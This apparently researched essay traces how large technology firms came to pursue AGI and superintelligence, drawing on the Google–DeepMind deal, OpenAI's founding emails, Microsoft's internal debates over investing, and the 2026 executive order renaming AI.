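# How large technology firms adopted AGI and superintelligence as corporate strategy

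## What the firms mean by AGI and superintelligence, and how their plans can be known

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at most intellectual tasks. Neither has an agreed technical test. For a long time neither had much to do with the plans of large companies, but that changed over about a decade. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up whose stated aim was AGI. In 2019 Microsoft began funding OpenAI, the laboratory that later made ChatGPT. By 2026 the leaders of Google, Microsoft and Meta all said their companies meant to build AGI or superintelligence, and they were spending on data centres and chips on a scale that fit that aim.

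Understanding how the firms came to that position depends partly on knowing what they mean by "AGI" and "superintelligence." A chief executive who promises superintelligence may be making a forecast or trying to sell subscriptions.

### One pair of words, several uses

Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 and began warning about the technology's dangers, defined both terms in an email to the Associated Press, which O'Brien reported in *Big Tech wants to build artificial general intelligence* (2024). Hinton uses "AGI" for AI that is at least as good as humans at nearly every cognitive task, and "superintelligence" for AGIs that are better than humans. He added that nobody agrees on what AGI means and that the standard has risen, since twenty years earlier people would happily have agreed that a system like GPT-4 had general intelligence.

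A prediction such as "AGI by 2030" means rather little without a definition of AGI, because the forecast date depends heavily on the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under the researchers' direction, defines AGI as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap arises because automating labour requires businesses to adopt the machines as well as someone to invent them. But rewording the question also moved the answers by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stayed the same.

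The companies have not settled on one definition of AGI. At DeepMind, AGI was a research goal from the founding in 2010. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also used it as a research goal in January 2024, when he said the company's long-term aim was "building full general intelligence" and listed abilities that would have to improve, such as reasoning, planning and coding. This goal gives researchers a direction but commits Meta to very little. Around the same time, Amazon used the term in a job title when the head scientist for its voice assistant Alexa became head scientist for AGI.

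The term AGI, though vague, had legal force in the agreements between OpenAI and Microsoft. As O'Brien described the arrangement in 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company's systems could "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Microsoft's commercial rights covered only technology from before that point.

OpenAI has also used the term AGI at a product launch. On 3 September 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, closed a briefing on the new GPT-6 Astra model with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares “AGI Era” With Astra Launch*. He had just said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, which is a much looser standard than the board decision in the 2024 arrangement.

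The meaning of "superintelligence" varies just as much, sometimes within one company. Meta uses "personal superintelligence" for its goal of giving each person a highly capable AI agent. Giella reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has also warned that humans could hardly keep control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Wang was presumably describing a different kind of system from the one Meta wants to give each person.

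Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, calls himself "AGI-pilled", insiders' slang for someone convinced that AGI is coming, but he qualifies the term. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026), which quotes a report in The Verge, says he accepts the label "in the sense that at an economy level" AI may bring startling changes. Someone could hold that view without believing that Wang's thousandfold mind is possible.

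### The order that renamed AI

On 29 September 2026 President Trump made the vocabulary even harder to interpret. The White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents.

The executive order gives Super Intelligence the existing legal definition of AI, which *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. A spam filter seems to qualify. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their old wording. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls the immediate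 change linguistic and warns organisations that they will have to manage two vocabularies for what may be the same systems. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to enact, a deadline that Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) calculates as 28 November.

Usage has been inconsistent since then. Giella found that officials mostly complied, though some departments still mix the terms. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects listed from its Office of Science had "AI" in their descriptions. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants Congress to reserve "SI" for large models that are near or past real superintelligence, which is roughly what the word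 meant before September.

No law requires private companies to adopt the White House's terminology, but some executives did. In *Satya Nadella and Marc Benioff, Toadies*, the technology writer Nick Heer (2026) counted four uses of "super intelligence" and none of "artificial" in an essay on AI safety that Nadella posted on 10 October. Around the same time, Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, renamed its AIForce product SIForce. Heer attributes both choices to flattery of the administration. There may also be a commercial reason. Wiley's lawyers expect the new term to spread into federal solicitations and procurement documents, and companies that sell to the government tend to use its terms.

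Nadella defended the term in an interview that the news site Semafor published on 21 October. *Microsoft CEO defends ‘superintelligence’ term, warns of AI security risks* (Quasim, 2026) reported in November that he said of the president, "He named it", and called it as good a name as any. His answer did not address what the systems can do. A few weeks earlier, before the order, he had said that any pursuit of superintelligence must help humanity, according to *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* (Compton, 2026). Pursuing something implies not having it yet, so in September he seems to have meant a future system. By late October he was defending the word as a name for the whole technology.

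This spoils a simple research method. Before 29 September 2026, an analyst could count how often executives said "superintelligence" to get a rough measure of how seriously they took the idea, or at least how seriously they wished to appear to take it. After that date, the count also includes uses of the word that are meant to be polite to Washington. Later statements are still informative, but only when the speaker attaches a claim that would make no sense about ordinary software. Wang's warning includes such a claim, but Benioff's product name does not.

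### Two groups of companies and one large bill

The companies in this history fall into two groups. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, exist mainly to build the most capable AI models. Large technology firms, such as Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Alibaba, earn most of their income from other businesses, including advertising, software, shopping, phones and cloud computing. The two groups overlap in DeepMind, which began as a lab and is now part of Google.

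The labs had the leading models and many of the people able to make them, but they were short of money, compute (the processing power that trains and runs models) and distribution (a ready route to hundreds of millions of customers). The large firms had all three, and several of them wanted better models than their own researchers had produced.

Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon has completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI for a stake of roughly 5%. If Amazon paid the same price for every share, that price would value OpenAI at about $1 trillion.

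The dependence is uncomfortable for both sides. Microsoft gave up its exclusive access to OpenAI's models in July 2026 (Malik, 2026, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*). By then it had set out to reach superintelligence by itself because the partnership had begun to feel confining, according to Dellinger (2026) in *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main*. Nadella also worries about the labs as customers. In a June 2026 interview with the analyst Ben Thompson, he argued that a cloud business cannot depend on one model company, since the leading labs will sooner or later build their own hardware. 卜 wrote up the interview for a Chinese financial news site in *微软CEO深度访谈*.

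Labs need so much outside money because most of the cost of creating a frontier model comes before the first sale. The developer pays researchers, runs many experiments, and then trains the model on a very large number of chips. Developers accept the expense because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve fairly predictably as training compute grows. Nadella told Semafor that these laws had worked far better than he would have imagined in 2018. He also described them as an empirical finding, like Moore's law for computer chips, and nobody has proved that they must continue.

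Because of this regularity, each generation of models takes more compute to train than the last. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, it grows 16- to 25-fold in two years. Cheaper and better chips offset some of the added cost, and the developer pays the rest.

After training come the running costs. Every answer uses chips and electricity, and an AI agent that works through the night uses a great deal of both. Customers pay by subscription or by the amount they use, and Nadella expects business software to combine the two. What is left after running costs has to repay the training bill:

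(price per use − running cost per use) × number of uses > cost of creating the model

Suppose a hypothetical model costs $2 billion to create, and its developer keeps 50 cents of each dollar of sales after running costs. The developer needs $4 billion of sales to break even. If the model stays competitive for a year, the developer must sell at a rate of $4 billion a year. If a rival overtakes it after six months, that rate rises to $8 billion a year.

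Six months may be too long an estimate. Sarma and colleagues report that four developers released major models between 17 November and 11 December 2025, and that each model briefly took top places on capability tests before the next one arrived.

A developer usually has to pay for its next model before the last one has earned back its cost. Labs cover the gap with investors' money, and when a cloud company invests, part of its money may come back as payment for computing. A large firm can use profits from its other businesses. It can also recover the cost without selling the model, by using it to improve a search engine or an office suite. Large firms therefore have ordinary business reasons to build frontier models, whatever their leaders think about superintelligence.

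### What insincerity would cost

Because "AGI" and "superintelligence" are so loosely defined, it is better to judge each piece of evidence by what the people behind it would have lost if they hadn't meant it.

Public letters and interviews are the weakest evidence of a firm's plans. No one can show that a firm has missed a goal with no date, and leaders can benefit from announcing one whether or not they believe in it. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told O'Brien that many researchers choosing an employer would prefer a place that aims at AGI and has the resources to attempt it over an "old-school AI institute". An executive who privately thought AGI was fifty years off could therefore still promise it to attract recruits. Public statements are good evidence of what leaders wanted an audience to think, and excellent evidence of when their tone changed.

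In the United States, a materially false statement in a securities filing can lead to regulatory action and shareholder lawsuits against a company and its officers, so the figures in filings for capital spending, purchase commitments and stakes in other companies deserve a good deal of trust. Filings are much weaker evidence of what a company's leaders believe. American law gives some protection to forward-looking statements that come with adequate warnings, so company lawyers keep the stated ambitions vague and the lists of risks long.

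Internal emails and memos are the best evidence of motive because people wrote them to colleagues who would act on them, and an executive who misleads the people making decisions will tend to get bad decisions. Some messages are misleading anyway. A manager who wants a bigger budget has a reason to exaggerate a rival's lead, so it matters who wrote a message, who received it, and what the writer was asking for.

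How a document became public also matters. Many of the emails now public came out through lawsuits, including Elon Musk's case against OpenAI. In American litigation, each side can demand large numbers of documents from the other, and its lawyers then submit to the court the ones that help their client. An email released this way is very probably genuine, but one side chose it from a larger set that the public never sees. A single alarmed message shows that one person was alarmed on one day, but it cannot show that the alarm was typical, even if the exhibits include no calmer messages. The other side's exhibits, where they exist, can help correct for this selection.

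Contract terms rank a step higher as evidence because they bind the parties that sign them, but it is still easy to read too much into them. The AGI clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI agreements, for example, does not prove that both companies expected AGI. The text of the clause does not show whether Microsoft's negotiators accepted it because they took AGI seriously and wanted the deal regardless, or because they thought AGI so remote that they were giving up nothing.

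Hiring and spending are the hardest evidence to fake, provided the hiring involves real salaries and not just new job titles. Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as a useful signal for forecasters because it reflects "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". That seems right, but it is hard to tell what the firms are betting on.

Nadella told Thompson that Microsoft divides its scarce computing power between cloud customers, its own high-margin products and internal research, and that it had turned down the "easy money" of selling raw chip capacity to many new AI labs. A data centre can serve any of those uses, so the total spent on it does not show which one its owner planned. Amazon's stake in OpenAI would also earn a large return if OpenAI became a very large software company without achieving AGI. A leader who gives superintelligence a one-in-ten chance might still spend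 heavily if missing it would mean losing the business.

Large payments are the hardest evidence to fake, but they reveal the least about a firm's reasons. An email can state a reason exactly, though its author spends no money by writing it. The most convincing cases are therefore those where a dated internal message gives a motive and a large payment follows soon after.

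## Google buys DeepMind, 2014 to 2022

Google, which made most of its money from search advertising, bought DeepMind in January 2014. DeepMind had no product or revenue at the time. Its main assets were its researchers and their plan to build AGI.

Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video-game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, had announced the plan in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. According to Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis stalled on stage before saying "AGI". He proposed to work out the general methods by which the brain learns and put those into software. He thought other researchers were wrong to try to write down every rule of thought or copy the brain's physical wiring. He had also come to meet Peter Thiel, the investor who funded the conference and who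 later supplied £1.4 million of an early £2 million in funding. Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman (later Microsoft's AI chief) founded the company in November 2010 with the mission to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else.

The mission sounded less far-fetched in 2013, when DeepMind showed a program that had learned to play seven Atari games, three of them better than people. It learned by reinforcement, starting with no knowledge of a game, trying moves and gradually favouring those that raised its score. Because the same method worked on different games, it looked like a small step towards general ability. *Inside big tech's quest for human-level A.I* (Kahn, 2020) compared the effect on Silicon Valley to a starter's pistol.

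Facebook, which was setting up its own AI lab at about that time, also wanted DeepMind. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that Google was buying it for more than $500 million. Google did not disclose the price, which Hodson later put at $600 million and Kahn at $650 million.

Google paid a lot for a company with no revenue, but the price doesn't show that it wanted AGI. Hodson points to a simpler motive, that Google would rather employ DeepMind's people than see them go to Facebook or Apple. Google's later spending is better evidence of its aims. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, kept funding it. By Kahn's figures, DeepMind's administrative expenses, including staff and computing, reached $746 million in 2018. But Google also got publicity for its money. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a world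 champion at the board game Go, about a decade earlier than experts had expected, and the start-up founder Chris Nicholson told Kahn that buying DeepMind was "the best marketing spend Google ever made".

### The conditions of the sale

Hassabis didn't have to sell DeepMind, because it had cash and he had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. He spent much of 2013 negotiating and got Google to agree that DeepMind would stay in London and operate separately. Google also agreed to set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology, two people familiar with the deal told Efrati.

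Five years later Hodson revealed that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. Under it, an Ethics Board would control DeepMind's core AGI technology whenever DeepMind created it, and Google could not take that technology on its own authority. The companies never named the board's members, though a source close to both told Hodson that all three founders had seats. The claim that the board had solid legal force rests on one anonymous person who knew the transaction, and DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about it.

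The contract is good evidence that the founders were serious about AGI. They could have used their bargaining power to seek a higher price, but they used it to control a technology that many computer scientists thought was decades away. The contract is weaker evidence that Google was serious, because Google was giving up rights to something it might never have had the chance to use.

It also left the rest of DeepMind exposed. In 2016 Suleyman set up a health division with an independent review panel, and promised that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and within a week DeepMind's health business was set to join it. The partner hospitals had three days' notice. DeepMind said that no contract had moved yet, and that none would without the hospital's consent. Mike Bracken, a panel member, had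 already quit because he worried that the panel was only for show, according to several people who knew of the episode. The panel's chair disagreed, and told Hodson that the panel had been more radical than Bracken expected because its members could speak openly.

DeepMind's managers meanwhile spent years asking for an independent legal structure. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises the same report and says the managers' proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups. Singh adds that an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work. It is unclear whether this board replaced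 the one in the original contract, but a board made up mostly of Google executives is a poor check on the company. The likely background was commercial. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* says Google was covering large losses and wanted to earn money from the research.

### Google Brain, the transformer and the unreleased chatbots

Google already had an advanced AI lab, Google Brain, when it bought DeepMind. Jeff Dean, a senior engineer, had helped found it, and its algorithms improved the search engine, Maps, the cloud business and Translate. *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016) describes the Translate overhaul at length. DeepMind had much less to show commercially. It billed other Alphabet companies £54 million in 2017, roughly a quarter of what it spent on staff. It also said that its algorithms for cooling data centres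 had cut Google's energy bill by 40%, but some insiders told Hodson that this claim was overblown.

For nine years Google funded two labs that competed for researchers and prestige: Google Brain, which worked close to Google's products, and DeepMind, which was devoted to AGI. Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that Google merged the labs in April 2023 to speed up its work after ChatGPT. Hassabis ran the combined unit until August 2026, when he became its chairman and Dean left to start a company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

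The most important invention for chatbots came from the Brain side of the company. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google Brain or Google Research, published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer. Earlier language models mostly processed text one word at a time, so each step of the calculation depended on the one before. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once and learns which are relevant to each other. Because many chips can share that work, developers could train much larger models on much more text. Anyone could use the published design, and OpenAI did so from 2018 in its GPT models (the T stands for "transformer"). By 2020, as Kahn describes, OpenAI was betting on size to a degree that few outside researchers thought sensible.

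Google built chatbots on the same design but kept them from the public. It described one, Meena, in January 2020 but released no public demonstration, citing safety and bias problems. Its successor, LaMDA, was fluent enough that a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, publicly argued in June 2022 that it was sentient. Google later fired him.

Google had reason to be cautious about releasing a chatbot. In 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot named Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist abuse. A false or offensive answer would also have harmed Google more than a start-up, since people came to Google for reliable information. Google probably had a commercial reason as well, because a page of search results has more room for advertisements than a chatbot's single answer. OpenAI, which had no search business to protect, also held back its full GPT-2 model in 2019 for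 fear of misuse, but released it nine months later.

This makes it hard to call AGI Google's corporate strategy before 2022. AGI was the aim of DeepMind, a London subsidiary that Google funded generously and tried to control more closely. Google's own decisions about AI were aimed at improving and protecting its existing products.

### What Larry Page is said to have believed

Larry Page, Google's co-founder and its chief executive when it bought DeepMind, may have wanted more from the deal than better products. His father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and Hodson reports that early in his career Page said he had built Google solely to found an AI company. If he meant it, buying DeepMind was broadly in line with his original plan.

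The best-known account of Larry Page's views comes from Elon Musk, who had been his friend. According to Readly's *The control key* (2023), Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind to keep an eye on it after Hassabis warned him that machines might become superintelligent and get rid of people. A few weeks later Musk described DeepMind to Page, which may have helped bring about the sale to Google that later alarmed Musk.

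On 28 April 2026 Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026), he told the jury that at a meeting in 2015 Page had predicted an AI utopia, dismissed the risks, and called him a "specieist", meaning someone biased towards their own species and against future digital minds. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" Musk said. He had an interest in telling this story, because he was arguing that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, and it helped his case to show that he had started it to protect humanity.

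But the story doesn't depend on Musk alone. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, set the argument at Musk's 44th birthday party in California's wine country in July 2015. In their version Page said that people would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would then compete for resources and the best would win. The reporters had spoken to two people who attended the party, according to a fuller copy of the article from The New York Times (2024). (The guests were Musk's friends and family, although Page was one of them.)

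The physicist Max Tegmark also recorded Page's views in his book *Life 3.0*, and his account is stronger evidence than Musk's testimony because Tegmark had no lawsuit to win. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, quoting a Wall Street Journal essay on the book, reports Page's argument that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong. A longer quotation in Tech Policy Press' *Digital eugenics and the extinction of humanity* includes his objection to any attempt to "stop or enslave" digital minds.

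Page very probably did hold some view of this kind, but there is reason to doubt that it guided Google. The company kept LaMDA in the laboratory, which would be an unlikely choice for a company run on the principle that the best minds should win. By then Page was also no longer running Alphabet, having stepped down in December 2019.

### OpenAI as an answer to Google

Google's work on AI helped prompt the founding of OpenAI, the rival that later pushed Google into releasing chatbots. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI. Since it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. The full text is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk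 v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails from the lawsuit and OpenAI's posts.

A month later, on 24 June, Altman sent a detailed plan for a lab that would "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". Musk answered, "Agree on all." Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists the exchange as Exhibit No. 5.

These dates are hard to reconcile with Musk's testimony if the quarrel with Page took place at the July party, because Musk would then have agreed to the plan before Page insulted him. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, which would put it before the agreement, and the two men may well have argued more than once. Either way, Altman proposed the lab, and his emails don't mention Page.

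Altman was also asking Musk for money and support, and he knew Musk was worried about AI. Soon after Google bought DeepMind, Musk had publicly warned of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five to ten years. Naming Google was a good way to persuade him, so the May email is better evidence of Musk's concerns than of Altman's motives.

Musk's own messages leave little doubt that it did move him. In November 2015 he proposed calling the lab "Freemind", to contrast with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He also wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because a figure like $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever other donors did not. He donated at least $38 million, by Roytburg's account, which was far less than he had promised.

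Musk and Altman did not mention this rivalry in the announcement they drafted that December. In his version of the opening, Altman wrote only that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". Privately, he told Musk on the day of the launch that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join. The next day, the new lab raised its founding staff's salaries by $100,000 each. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had come from Google Brain. The founders also had motives besides competing with Google. Brockman wanted the lab to enter the field as a neutral group that collaborated widely, and told Musk that this was the best way to become a leading research institution.

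Musk's fear of DeepMind grew after OpenAI's launch. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and in January 2018 he told his co-founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". By then, unlike in 2016, he was pressing for a bigger role for Tesla, his car company, which he soon called the only path that could hope to compete. That gave him a reason to make OpenAI's prospects sound bleak.

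Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That December he said that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google was "0%. Not 1%". He added that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately". Altman asked to meet to discuss how to raise the money, and wrote that OpenAI had a good plan and a good path to the capital but was not executing quickly enough.

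## Microsoft invests in OpenAI, 2015 to 2023

Much of the capital Altman sought came from Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, seven months after Musk said the lab needed billions a year. By January 2023, Microsoft's commitments had reached $13 billion.

Microsoft's executives may have invested in OpenAI because they feared Google's lead in AI, feared that Amazon would win OpenAI as a cloud customer, or believed that OpenAI would build AGI. They argued about OpenAI by email for years before investing, and their emails make it possible to tell these motives apart, at least roughly.

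Many of those emails became public because Musk sued Microsoft along with OpenAI. The technology news site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents, a partial record selected to support Musk's case that Microsoft had knowingly helped turn a charity into a business. His lawyers had less reason to look for emails about AGI than about profit, so a shortage of AGI enthusiasts in the exhibits is only weak evidence that Microsoft had none. DW reported that Musk lost on 18 May 2026, when the judge accepted an advisory jury's finding that he had sued too late. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors never had to decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach of charitable trust.

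### A discount for a famous customer

On 12 December 2015, hours after OpenAI announced its founding, Nadella wrote to his team, "Did we get called to participate?" OpenAI's listed donors included Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud business that Microsoft's Azure was trying to catch up with. AWS "seems to have sneaked in there", he wrote, and he wondered how open the new lab could be if it depended on Amazon's cloud alone. He seems to have been thinking of OpenAI as a prominent customer that had gone to a competitor.

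Amazon had agreed to supply OpenAI with $50 million of computing for $10 million, under a contract that came up for renewal in September 2016. That August, Microsoft staff prepared a slide deck on how to win OpenAI's business. They expected the deal to bring Microsoft "thought leadership" in AI, a new audience of developers and start-ups, and a "halo effect" for Azure's launch of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models.

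Altman told Musk that he had negotiated a $50 million "compute donation" from Microsoft over three years. Musk said he slightly preferred Nadella to Amazon's Jeff Bezos but hated Microsoft's marketing department. GeekWire reported that in the same exchange Musk approved a revised proposal and added that it would be "worth way more than $50M" not to look like a tool of Microsoft's marketing.

PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* gives the terms as Microsoft's executives later described them. OpenAI agreed to pay $10 million for $60 million of Azure services, which fits Altman's figure for the donation. It paid 24 cents per GPU-hour, against a list price of $1.15. Microsoft expected to lose $15 million on the deal over three years, but OpenAI used the chips twice as fast as planned.

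In June 2017 Musk asked Nadella for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs. OpenAI wanted the chips partly for Dota 2, a video game in which it was training software to beat professional players. On 11 August OpenAI's program won a one-against-one match, and Nadella sent congratulations. Altman then asked for help with the full five-against-five game. He estimated that it would take about $300 million of computing at list prices, of which OpenAI could pay only part, and predicted "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI".

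Jason Zander, who ran Azure, calculated that the deal would cost Microsoft about $150 million more than the existing contract and called it "a non-starter". He was willing to write off a moderate loss as marketing, since support from Altman and Musk would help Azure. But a loss this large would make sense only if the deal directly brought in more than $500 million of extra revenue that Microsoft couldn't get more efficiently, he wrote in an email quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*.

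Altman came back with a new offer to share OpenAI's technology with Xbox, Microsoft's games business, in exchange for more support. The Xbox team liked the idea but would not cover the extra $35 million to $50 million in Azure credits. Microsoft was still treating OpenAI much like a sports team seeking sponsorship, and the price now exceeded the value of the publicity.

### The argument of January 2018

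Nadella raised the question again on 10 January 2018, in an email quoted in Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026). He wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it might help Microsoft get ahead. But Musk was telling everyone that OpenAI was on the verge of "some big AGI breakthroughs", and Nadella thought the lab was pushing AI further than any team inside Microsoft or among its partners.

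Musk was an odd source for this optimism, because in the same month he told OpenAI's other founders that they were on a path to certain failure relative to Google. Nadella did not say when he had heard Musk's optimistic view, so Musk may have changed his mind, or he may have been promoting the lab to outsiders while privately despairing of it.

Nadella's senior technical colleagues did not believe the AGI claim. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI". Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and seen no immediate AGI breakthrough. Both also thought the existing arrangement served Microsoft poorly. OpenAI rented discounted chips and gave nothing back that Microsoft's researchers could learn from, and Scott complained that it treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

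Eric Horvitz, another senior scientist, had tried to interest Brockman in a joint project on AI that extends human intellect. The conversation was friendly but did not lead to a project. Horvitz suspected that OpenAI was working on Dota to show "how AI can crush humans", because Musk wanted people to worry about AI's power.

The group was more worried about losing OpenAI to Amazon than excited about AGI. Brett Tanzer, an Azure executive who dealt with Altman, reported that OpenAI's people had been "across the lake" at Amazon's headquarters in Seattle. Scott imagined them going to Amazon "in a huff" and disparaging Azure on the way out, though he wasn't sure that preventing this justified giving OpenAI what it wanted. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would leave and then "land with some big new innovation" that it shared with Amazon. He thought Microsoft should walk away only if it was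 convinced that OpenAI would never produce anything of unique value to its cloud partner.

Zander's argument doesn't depend on a belief in AGI, only on a modest chance that OpenAI would invent something useful, which a competitor would then have. Microsoft plainly feared Amazon in January 2018, but not enough to approve even a discount for OpenAI. OpenAI did leave, but for Google, which supplied the computing for the Dota project.

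By March OpenAI was describing plans for a commercial arm. On 7 March Scott asked colleagues whether the big donors knew, because he couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Musk's lawyers emphasized this email. Testifying in May 2026, Scott said he had only been asking whether OpenAI had the standing to pursue such plans, and that the donor he had in mind was Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder, who sat on Microsoft's board. Scott also said he did not know, when he wrote the email, whether OpenAI released its technology openly. GeekWire reports that a lawyer for Musk challenged this by producing an earlier message in which Horvitz had told Scott that OpenAI shared its work.

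Later in 2018, over dinner with Altman, Scott learned that Hoffman was investing in the new for-profit company. He also learned that OpenAI was raising $500 million and would limit what investors could earn, a structure he had never seen.

### What changed by June 2019

OpenAI says it announced the "capped-profit" company in March 2019. Investors could buy a share of its profits up to a limit, and anything above the limit would go to the non-profit. This answered the main complaint of January 2018, because Microsoft could now get a financial stake and rights to the technology for its money. *Nadella to testify on role in OpenAI's founding*, an AFP report carried by TechCentral.ie (2026), says Musk expected to use the emails to show that Microsoft invested only once a profit looked possible. There is some truth in that, but being able to invest on these terms doesn't explain why Scott, who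 had seen so little point in paying OpenAI, now wanted to.

Scott gave his reasons on 12 June 2019 in an email to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder. The exchange, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), was first released in the American antitrust case against Google, not by Musk's lawyers. Scott wrote that he had been highly dismissive of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they competed over game-playing stunts, and that this "was a mistake". The labs had since used the computing systems they built for games to develop language models, which Microsoft could not easily copy. When he looked into how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models, he "got very, very worried".

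His main example was BERT, a language model that Google had built on the transformer design. Microsoft had the template for the model but still needed about six months to train the large version, because its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Google had already had BERT for at least six months before that. This gave it a year to put BERT into its products and start on bigger models while Microsoft was learning to train one with 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Scott saw the effects in Google Search, which had just jumped by 10 percentage points on a question-answering measure that Microsoft tracked, and in Gmail, where he found the autocomplete "scarily good". He judged Microsoft to be several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

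Nadella replied that evening, copying in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer. "Very good email that explains, why I want us to do this," he wrote, adding that it also explained why the infrastructure staff would then have to deliver. Microsoft announced the investment the following month.

In *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, Confino (2024) read the email as a sign that both Google and OpenAI had spooked Microsoft. Scott named OpenAI among the ambitious labs, but his examples of Microsoft falling behind were all about Google.

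Scott also had a reason to make the situation sound bad, because Gates was against the deal. Nadella testified in a deposition that Gates was clear in "wanting us to just do our own". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet*, reports that Nadella recalled Gates telling him he was going to "burn this billion dollars". Still, inventing the six months spent on BERT would have been risky for Scott, since colleagues could check.

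In a June memo, Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve the $1 billion investment in OpenAI. In an appendix that amounted to a reply to Gates, Scott wrote that without OpenAI, Microsoft had "gaps in experience and talent" that would make its own programme slow and risky. Kahn (2023) adds in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that the company had tried and failed to hire a big-name AI scientist.

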